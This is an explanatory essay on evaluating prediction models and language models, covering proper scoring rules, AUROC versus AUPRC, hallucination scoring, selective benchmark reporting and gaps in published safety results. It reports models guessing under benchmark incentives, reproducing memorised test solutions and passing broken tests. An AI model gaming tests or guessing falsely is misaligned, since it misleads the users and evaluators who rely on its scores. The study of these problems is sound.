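| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.184 | 0.189 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The wrong model has higher accuracy and F1. It produces 85 fewer false alarms but misses 15 more cases, which is 70 fewer errors if both kinds are weighted equally, as they are in accuracy. But the doctors set their threshold at 10% because they consider a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm. By that standard, the 15 extra missed cases are as bad as 135 false alarms, which is more than the 85 the model avoids.

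The Brier score is the average squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. It is strictly proper, so on average only the correct probabilities get the best score. AUROC and net benefit are "semi-proper", meaning that wrong probabilities can tie with the correct ones but not beat them. AUROC ties here because both models rank the patients in the same order.

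Van Calster and colleagues simulated a larger experiment of this kind. They invented a condition that 30% of people have, generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each from known probabilities, and compared the correct model with ten distorted ones at a 10% threshold. The correct model was 41% accurate. A model that pushed every probability under 50% towards zero, and every other one towards 100%, was 74% accurate, but its net benefit was less than half the correct model's.

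Accuracy becomes semi-proper at a threshold of 50%, where both kinds of error count equally, and F1 becomes semi-proper when the threshold equals the share of people who have the condition. Few medical decisions use either threshold. Sensitivity and specificity are each improper on their own, because a model can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everyone and 100% specificity by flagging no one. Van Calster and colleagues accept them as extra descriptive measures if researchers report them together.

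A proper measure can still be the wrong one for a decision. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) tried the Brier score in four common clinical situations and found that it could rank tests in an order that made no clinical sense. The score depends on how common the disease is and does not reflect which errors matter more, which is why Van Calster and colleagues ask for a separate measure of utility.

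### What happened when ADNEX was corrected

Van Calster and colleagues also recalibrated ADNEX, adjusting its probabilities to fit the 894 women better. This raised most of the probabilities but didn't change the women's ranking by predicted risk. The results at the 10% threshold changed as follows.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Actual cancers ÷ predicted cancers | 1.23 | 1.00 |
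| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 98% |
| Specificity | 64% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

After the correction, all the strictly proper measures improved, but accuracy, F1 and most of the other summaries of right and wrong classifications got worse. A developer who judged the model by accuracy would have rejected the correction.

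These results support recalibration less strongly than they appear to, however. Van Calster and colleagues tested the correction on the same women they had fitted it to, so the predicted number of cancers was bound to match the actual number. Net benefit also hardly changed. The corrected model caught about 13 more cancers and raised about 105 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra cancer, when the threshold allows nine. A hospital unsure whether this trade is worthwhile could reasonably keep the original model or raise the threshold. Recalibration matters more when patients see the probability, because a woman told that her risk is 20% may make plans based on that figure, whatever the threshold.

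### The F score in a cancer clinic

Many medical studies of AI use the measures that Van Calster and colleagues advise against. *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence*, a review of AI for brain tumour scans, reports that 45 of 61 studies used accuracy and 17 used F1. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies in 17 specialties, and most of the studies did not assess calibration or include decision curves.

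F1 used to be rare in medical journals. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) found fewer than 100 papers that mentioned an F score in 2013 and nearly 3,000 in 2023. To see how this growth might affect medical decisions, Assel and Vickers imagined four tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have. The cancer can become incurable if missed, so doctors are willing to do up to ten biopsies to find one case.

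| Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 0.111 |
| 90% | 60% | 51% | 0.144 |
| 95% | 50% | 48% | 0.146 |
| 99% | 47% | 48% | 0.151 |

The first test has the best F1 score, but it misses 40% of the cancers. Among 10,000 patients, replacing it with the last test would lead to 4,220 more biopsies and find 780 more cancers. That is between five and six biopsies per extra cancer, well within what the doctors would accept.

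Researchers can give sensitivity more weight than PPV in the F score by changing a parameter called β, but they rarely do. Assel and Vickers found 13,531 records for F1 and 88 for F2, which favours sensitivity. Changing β does not solve the problem, because the right value depends on how common the disease is. At a threshold of 10%, F3 ranks the four tests correctly when 20% of patients have the cancer, but not when 12.5% do.

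Assel and Vickers looked for cases in which the F score fails, so their example does not show how often it misleads in practice. When only 9% of patients have the cancer and the threshold is 10%, F1 and net benefit agree on the best test. Still, the F score is a poor basis for choosing a test, because it can give the best score to the one that misses 40% of cancers.

F1 also ignores true negatives, the people correctly predicted not to have the condition. If testers counted benign rather than malignant tumours as the "cases", ADNEX's F1 would fall from 0.82 to 0.76, even though no woman's prediction would change.

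### Precision and recall for rare events

Machine learning researchers have a serious reason for preferring precision and recall. Astronomers expect roughly one in 10,000 galaxies to be a gravitational lens, a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of objects behind it. Suppose a program that searches for lenses detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other galaxies. In a survey of a million galaxies, it would find 90 lenses and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Its AUROC could be excellent, but fewer than one in a hundred flags would be right, and an astronomer would have to check every flagged galaxy.

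*Gravitational Lenses in UNIONS and Euclid (GLUE) I* (2025) recommends plotting precision against recall, though it calls AUROC perhaps the best single number. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for problems where researchers must limit the share of flags that are false.

The usual alternative to AUROC is AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. *VAE-Inf* (2026) justifies using AUPRC by arguing that common, normal cases can dominate AUROC, so a big improvement on the rare cases barely changes it. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) likewise picks the version of its classifier with the highest AUPRC, because many of the abnormalities it looks for are rare.

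In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that the two measures differ mainly in how they weight ranking mistakes. AUROC weights all mistakes equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes among the highest scores. They argue that AUPRC is not better simply because cases are rare.

Suppose a model ranks ten patients by risk, and the two who are ill come second and ninth. Moving either of them up one place would improve the ranking.

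| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients ranked 2nd and 9th | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Ill patients ranked 1st and 9th | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Ill patients ranked 2nd and 8th | 0.56 | 0.38 |

(The AUPRC column uses average precision, a common approximation.) AUPRC suits a company choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, because the company cares mostly about the top of the ranked list. A screening programme that must not miss a cancer cares about the ill patient ranked near the bottom, and AUPRC barely rises when a model moves that patient up. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for screening, and for comparing models when nobody knows yet how people will use them.

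AUPRC can also favour one group over another. If a disease is more common in one group, that group tends to fill the top of the ranking, where improvements raise AUPRC most. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% of people ill in the first and 1% in the second, and repeatedly chose small random changes to the ranking that raised the overall AUPRC. The ranking improved for the first group and got worse for the second. When they instead chose changes that raised AUROC, the ranking improved for both groups. Experiments on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar rates, and clearer signs of the effect where the rates were further apart.

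They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for rare events. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim.

The proof concerns how to choose between models, so it doesn't answer the astronomers' complaint about what a reader learns from a single figure. They are right that AUROC does not show how many false alarms to expect. Van Calster and colleagues agree that AUROC is not enough on its own, but they would add net benefit rather than AUPRC, because AUPRC leaves out true negatives and depends on how common the condition is. A model that ranks at random has an AUPRC of about 0.49 if 49% of patients are ill and 0.07 if 7% are, so readers cannot compare AUPRC across hospitals.

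Ignoring true negatives does little harm in astronomy, where a galaxy is unaffected by how it is classified. It does more harm in medicine, where correctly identifying a tumour as benign can spare a woman advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about tasks such as finding spots on a scan, where nobody can count the "non-spots", and precision and recall may well be better for those tasks.

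### What clinicians ask for

In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study, clinicians said it was hard to know what an AUROC meant in practice. Some wanted sensitivity and specificity with the relevant thresholds, which they could translate into missed cases and false alarms. One said that a model with a score of 0.88 is still not good if the balance between sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand.

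Doctors may find net benefit even less familiar than AUROC, and a difference of 0.014 means little until someone explains the unit. But with sensitivity and specificity, doctors must weigh missed cancers against false alarms themselves. Recalibration raised sensitivity from 95% to 98% and lowered specificity from 64% to 42%, and few people could say whether that was an improvement without working out the number of false alarms per extra cancer detected.

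Developers could satisfy both sides with little extra work by publishing the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) at several thresholds. Readers could then calculate sensitivity, PPV, F1 or net benefit. They would still need the calibration plot, because the counts do not show whether patients given a 30% risk actually have a 30% risk.

### What the reporting guideline requires

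*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the main guideline for studies of medical prediction models, lets researchers choose which performance measures to report. It updated the 2015 TRIPOD checklist to cover machine learning. The new checklist has 27 main items, chosen after two rounds of expert surveys, the second with 200 participants from 27 countries.

Under the checklist, researchers should name all the measures and plots they used, such as those for discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, and explain why they chose them. They should also report results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and say where the study's protocol is available or that there was none. Anyone who develops a model that sorts patients into classes should explain how they chose the thresholds, but that item does not apply to studies that only evaluate an existing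 model.

Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI covers how to report a study and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. A paper that reported only accuracy and F1 could therefore comply if it gave its reasons. Assel and Vickers describe net benefit as a method that TRIPOD+AI recommends, which goes further than the checklist's wording. The guideline's glossary lends their description some support, since it defines model evaluation as estimating discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. Van Calster was on the guideline's steering group, and Collins, who led the guideline, co-wrote the paper on the 32 measures.

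Requiring researchers to explain their choice of measures is weaker than requiring them to publish specific ones, but it can cover cases that a fixed list would get wrong, such as finding spots on a scan. However, researchers can usually think of a reason to report the measure on which their model did best. Riley and colleagues, including Collins, are stricter. They treat a calibration plot as part of the minimum for testing any clinical model on new data, and want clinical usefulness assessed, for example with net benefit, whenever the predictions are meant to guide decisions.

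### Confidence and guessing in language models

Language models raise similar questions. Users want to know how far to trust an answer, and whether the model will respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published by OpenAI in 2023, includes a calibration plot based on multiple-choice exam questions, for which the model assigns a probability to each option. Before the final stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, these probabilities differed from the share of correct answers by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Afterwards, the average gap was 7.4 points. The method works less well for ordinary conversation, because a long answer contains many claims and the probability of its exact wording is weak evidence of whether each claim is true.

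*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring benchmarks encourages models to state falsehoods. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore never scores worse than one that admits ignorance, and sometimes scores better. Developers who train and select models for high scores end up with models that guess.

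They propose telling the model in the question how confident it should be before it answers, and deducting points for mistakes accordingly. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. At 90%, that is nine points, so answering raises the model's score on average only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right. The penalty has the same form as the weight in net benefit because both make acting and holding back equally good for someone exactly at the threshold.

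OpenAI's published results for two of its 2025 models show how much the scoring rule matters. The test was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. It scores higher overall only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.04 points. A penalty that small would suit someone willing to act on an answer with a 4% chance of being right.

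A programmer whose software automatically checks every attempt loses little when a model guesses wrong, so accuracy may be all that matters to them. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine could be harmed by a wrong answer. A developer cannot choose one penalty for wrong answers that suits both users, but it can publish the shares of right, wrong and missing answers so that readers can apply their own penalties.

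## The case for complete and comparable benchmark results

Some researchers think the main fault in published results is selective reporting, which means choosing which results to publish after seeing them, or choosing tests because the model does well on them. Selection can distort any measure, including calibration plots and results for separate groups of people. For example, the shares of right, wrong and missing answers on one test are less useful to readers if the developer ran 19 other tests and left them out.

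Suppose two companies have equally good models and run both on the same 20 benchmarks. By chance, each model will probably score higher on about half. If each company publishes only the benchmarks where its own model scored higher, both can use accurate numbers to announce a model that beats its rival on every test shown.

### Which benchmarks developers highlight

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced new models in 2025. The developers, who included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, released 139 models and mentioned 231 different benchmarks.

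| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that only one developer used | 63.2% (146 of 231) |
| Benchmarks that appeared in only one release | 38.5% (89 of 231) |
| Releases that mentioned the most popular benchmark, AIME 2025 | 46.8% |
| Releases that mentioned the tenth most popular, MMMLU | 24.5% |
| Releases that mentioned the 15th most popular, HMMT 2025 | 16.0% |

Even the most popular benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. A customer choosing between two models might therefore find few tests on which both developers had reported results.

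Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers also reported their models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created themselves, more than half of which dated from 2025. A company may write its own test because no suitable one exists, but it also gets to choose the tasks. None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety.

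The study covers one year of announcements and excludes model cards and technical reports, so a result missing from an announcement may appear in a longer document. Some of the variety in tests is harmless, because a model that generates images needs different tests from one that writes code. Most importantly, Baack and colleagues could not see which tests the developers had run but not reported. Their figures are good evidence that readers can't easily compare announcements, but they don't show how often developers hide bad results.

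### How picking the best score inflates it

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 80%, and tests them on 400 questions. If each variant has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the measured scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, so one variant might score 78% and another 82%. The developer publishes only the highest score.

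The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The published score will therefore be about 83%, or 3 points too high, even if nobody makes an error or invents a number. Testing more variants increases the inflation, but each additional variant adds less.

| Variants tested | Best score above the mean, in standard deviations | Inflation if the standard deviation is 2 points |
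|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |

Picking the best of several variants inflates the score more on short tests. With 30 questions instead of 400, the standard deviation would be about 7 points, and the best of ten variants would score about 11 points too high.

Developers test several variants because some may really be better than others. If luck and true differences between variants each spread scores by a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will score about 4.4 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead will be real. Testing the winner again on new questions would remove the luck and keep the real improvement.

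### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million Chatbot Arena contests, covering 243 models. They found that the platform let developers test several unreleased variants at once without publishing all the scores. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

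"The Leaderboard Illusion" doesn't show how much Meta or Google gained from testing private variants on Chatbot Arena, because those variants' scores weren't available. It instead reports an experiment in which two identical copies of a model were submitted and scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

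A simulation in the paper is less useful because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has models on the leaderboard.

The leaderboard's operator, Arena, replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's share of the vote from 50% to under 52%. It added that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in, and that any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle. Arena also promised that if more than ten variants had been tested at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected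 2,000 votes after release.

Arena also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was within the expected noise. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes only its best score takes advantage of noise. The intervals were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. At that level of noise, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average.

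As Arena says, new votes would correct this, but they wouldn't correct for a variant that suits Arena's voters better than it suits other users. Arena thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Its first response, which stressed that it publishes scores only for models that developers release, disappointed the programmer Simon Willison. He thinks the unpublished scores would help people judge how well each company is doing at building useful models.

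### How test settings change a score

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. This confused users, who did not find it better than some models ranked below it. One possible explanation, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", from the one it gave users. If so, the ranking was for a model the public could not use.

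Even when everyone tests the same version, the score depends on the settings, such as which tools the model can use. Other settings also matter:

- **Prompt.** Testers can word a question differently or put worked examples before it. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 publications, cite research showing that even small changes in wording or format can alter results significantly.
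- **Number of tries.** A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent tries 83% of the time. Only users who can check every attempt benefit from the higher figure.
- **Computing budget.** Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. Few customers would spend that much on their own questions.

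Developers could address much of this by publishing their settings, but few of these are public. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For example, 93.9% lacked the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

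Independent checks were also rare, since 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the threshold makes no allowance for chance, and developers may have published some of the missing settings in documents that the database does not cover. But they suggest that readers should not assume two scores with the same label come from the same test.

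### Publishing the result for every test item

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, want developers to publish each model's result on every test item, along with information about the item. They also want developers to break down results by features likely to affect performance. They cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

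An average can hide strange failures. One AI system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists, but it missed several cancers that all six found. Another system sorted photographs into categories such as "ship" and "horse" very accurately, but researchers discovered that it was relying on backgrounds and on watermarks that named the source of the picture.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a public archive of over 10.7 million answers to more than 160,000 test items. One test in the archive contains about 1,000 simple deduction puzzles. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models tended to solve them, they got three groups: puzzles whose answer was "sheep", those with "wolf", and those with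 "mouse" or "cat", with only nine exceptions. The test is supposed to measure deduction, but some of the difference between models seems to come from which animals they tend to name, a pattern nobody could have found from the average scores.

Results for each question can also reveal faulty ones. If models that do well on the rest of a test do badly on one question, that question may be ambiguous or its official answer may be wrong.

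Critics of item-level publication worry about contamination, which happens when a model learns the test questions or answers during training. The archive's creators reply that developers could hold some items back or publish them after a delay. They also argue that publication takes less work than it seems to, because developers already have the models' answers and would mainly need to convert, check and upload them. Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy or practical problems will sometimes prevent publication.

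### Standard forms and shared records

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short reporting form for language models and other general-purpose systems. For each result, the developer would name the ability tested, the benchmark, the measure and the prompting method. The form also has space for the languages tested, safety results and outside risk assessments. Developers would still choose which tests to run, because Dhar and colleagues don't want the form to impose high computing costs.

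The form was tried on existing models. The completed form for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, lists 11 capability results but leaves the measure blank for six of them and leaves the whole safety section blank. These blanks at least show readers that information is missing.

Evaluation Cards mainly organise results that are already public. Reuel and colleagues built a website that collects scores, traces each one to a particular version of a test, and flags missing settings and conflicting reports. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is actually its accuracy on a smaller test called MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The site doesn't grade developers or penalise them for gaps.

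A simpler remedy would be to require every developer to run the same fixed set of tests under the same settings and report all the results.

| Proposal | What developers would publish | What they could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Item-level results (Burnell and colleagues) | The result on every item of each test | Tests they never mention |
| EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues) | A short form giving the measure and prompting method for each result | Any test they choose not to list |
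| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | Nothing compulsory, though the site flags gaps | Anything, with some gaps visible |
| No retraction of scores (Singh and colleagues) | The score of every variant they submit to Chatbot Arena | Variants they test elsewhere |
| Fixed common set | Results on tests that someone else has chosen | Results on all other tests |

Only the common set would stop developers from choosing flattering tests, but they could still try many variants in private and submit the best. Burnell and colleagues come closest to addressing this, since they would ideally like to see results from every run when researchers are tuning a model. But outsiders can't easily find out how many runs there were. Developers could also name their tests in advance, as the FDA recommends for subgroup analyses of medical devices. Reuel and colleagues' record has a field for a link to such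 a plan, but the field was empty for every benchmark.

Somebody would also have to enforce these rules. Burnell and colleagues suggest that journals, conferences and funders could require item-level results. Their co-author Melanie Mitchell (not the Mitchell of the model card paper) told the Santa Fe Institute that such requirements would not be enough, because so much AI development happens in companies. She suggested that the next step might be regulatory approval, like the FDA's for medical products.

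### Why developers resist a fixed list

Developers have a good argument against a fixed list, because tests go out of date or prove faulty. The clearest example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 from an earlier one, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems. It became a standard measure in announcements of leading models.

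OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark that February. The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

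Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, the model reproduced a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the test in training.

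OpenAI advised other developers to report a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. After OpenAI audited that benchmark too, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the test. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. A regulator that had followed OpenAI's original advice and made SWE-bench Pro compulsory would have required every developer to publish a misleading number.

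However, developers do not always drop a faulty test. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular set of difficult academic questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the mentions of the benchmark in that year's announcements came after the report. If developers decide for themselves when a test is too flawed to use, they can keep the flawed tests on which their models still score well. OpenAI's decisions were easier to trust because it published its reasons, with examples.

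A fixed list also encourages developers to train models specifically for the benchmarks on it. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark designed to resemble Chatbot Arena. When data from Chatbot Arena made up 70% of the mixture, the model won 49.9% of its comparisons, up from 23.5% with none, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that the result may not apply to its own leaderboard, where people vote on new questions every day, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and a language model as the judge. The objection is fair, but a compulsory list would probably resemble ArenaHard more than Arena's leaderboard.

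Even Mitchell and colleagues, who invented the model card, thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise the cards enough to prevent misleading results, intentional or not.

Changing the common tests regularly would address part of the developers' objection, though it would make scores harder to compare from one year to the next. OpenAI recommends privately written tests because models are less likely to have seen them. But outsiders can't look for faults in questions they can't read, and both programming benchmarks had faults that took teams of engineers to find. One compromise is to keep a test secret while it is in use and publish every question and answer when it is retired.

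## The case for reporting safety results as fully as capability results

None of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in launch announcements from 2025 tested safety. Safety researchers and transparency campaigners think developers should publish safety results as fully as capability results, mainly because unsafe models can harm people who never chose to use them. A company that buys a language model for programming soon finds out whether it programs well, but a hospital patient has no chance to test whether hackers could use the same model to disable the hospital's computer systems.

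Market pressure is unlikely to correct the imbalance. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that capability results help companies sell their models, whereas risk results could expose them to lawsuits.

### Three counts of what developers publish

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six. Two people scored each answer independently, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then dispute their scores. The questions cover topics from training data to water use, and some allow a direct comparison between capabilities, risks and mitigations (measures to reduce the risks).

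| Companies that published | Capabilities | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 12 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | 2 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

The four companies with risk results were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Only results published at release counted, which may be why Google got no credit for the results of chemical and biological tests it published for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025.

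The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This drop is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because the researchers kept only nine of the old questions unchanged and made some of the others stricter. The gap between capability and risk results is more reliable, because both sets of results come from the same companies in the same year.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the Stanford University institute HAI, checked seven leading models against two lists of nine benchmarks. One list covers general abilities such as mathematics and programming, and the other covers "responsible AI", which includes bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse.

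| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

These figures understate how much safety testing developers do. Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers also run internal tests, which the table omits because it covers only a list of shared benchmarks. Some kinds of safety are also hard to score with a shared benchmark, since a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. But the table shows that anyone comparing two models' safety will rarely find the same test reported for both.

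The third count is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including completed surveys from five of them. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. The grades for risk assessment were as follows.

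| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F |

The grades reflect both companies' openness and the quality of their tests, and the institute admits that poor practice is hard to distinguish from poor disclosure when companies control what they release. Its evidence also suggests that Stanford HAI missed some results. Stanford HAI lists no responsible AI benchmark results for Grok 4.1, but the institute found results for two of those benchmarks, Cybench and WMDP, in the model's card.

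The panel criticised even the leading companies, finding that none had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. These trials measure how much better people do at a potentially harmful task with the model's help than without it. (Google's report on a closely related model, Gemini 3 Pro, does include preliminary results from an outside laboratory's trial.) Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Companies also disclosed little about the risks of using a model internally before release. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to internal use, and it said the outside testers did not finish until after a period of broad use inside the company.

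### What a usable report contains

A score on a dangerous-capability test is hard to interpret on its own. If a model gets 59% on a virology test, readers need to know how hard the questions were, how well experts did, and whether the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

STREAM ("Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") is a checklist of such details. Its first version covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers wrote it in 2025 after consulting experts from governments, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. It has 28 items in six groups, but no single test needs to satisfy all of them because some are alternatives.

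| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which ability and which kind of attack the test concerns; which results would suggest or rule out a dangerous ability; a sample question and answer |
| Test design and grading | The number and type of questions; how the testers wrote and checked the marking criteria; who or what graded the answers, and how far the graders agreed |
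| Elicitation | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were active; the prompts, tools and other methods used to draw out the model's abilities |
| Model's performance | The average or best score; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How well human experts did, who they were and how the testers recruited them, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
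| Interpretation | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; which results would have changed the conclusion; predictions about near-term progress; how long staff had to interpret the results before release; any notable disagreements |

Elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's abilities, affects both capability and safety scores, but developers have opposite incentives in the two cases. A developer that wants a high score in mathematics will give the model good tools and plenty of computation. On a test of whether the model can help someone build weapons, a low score is more convenient for the developer, and testers can get one by making little effort. Readers who don't know the testing conditions can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing.

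STREAM also lets developers withhold sensitive details and still get credit if an outside party has seen the details and vouches for them publicly.

### What three reports from 2025 left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. Other companies had published no report, or too little about their chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

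Eight of the 23 criteria in the summary of results were fully met by at least one report for at least one test. Another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report. The totals for individual tests were lower. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, but only eight of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most five of 19.

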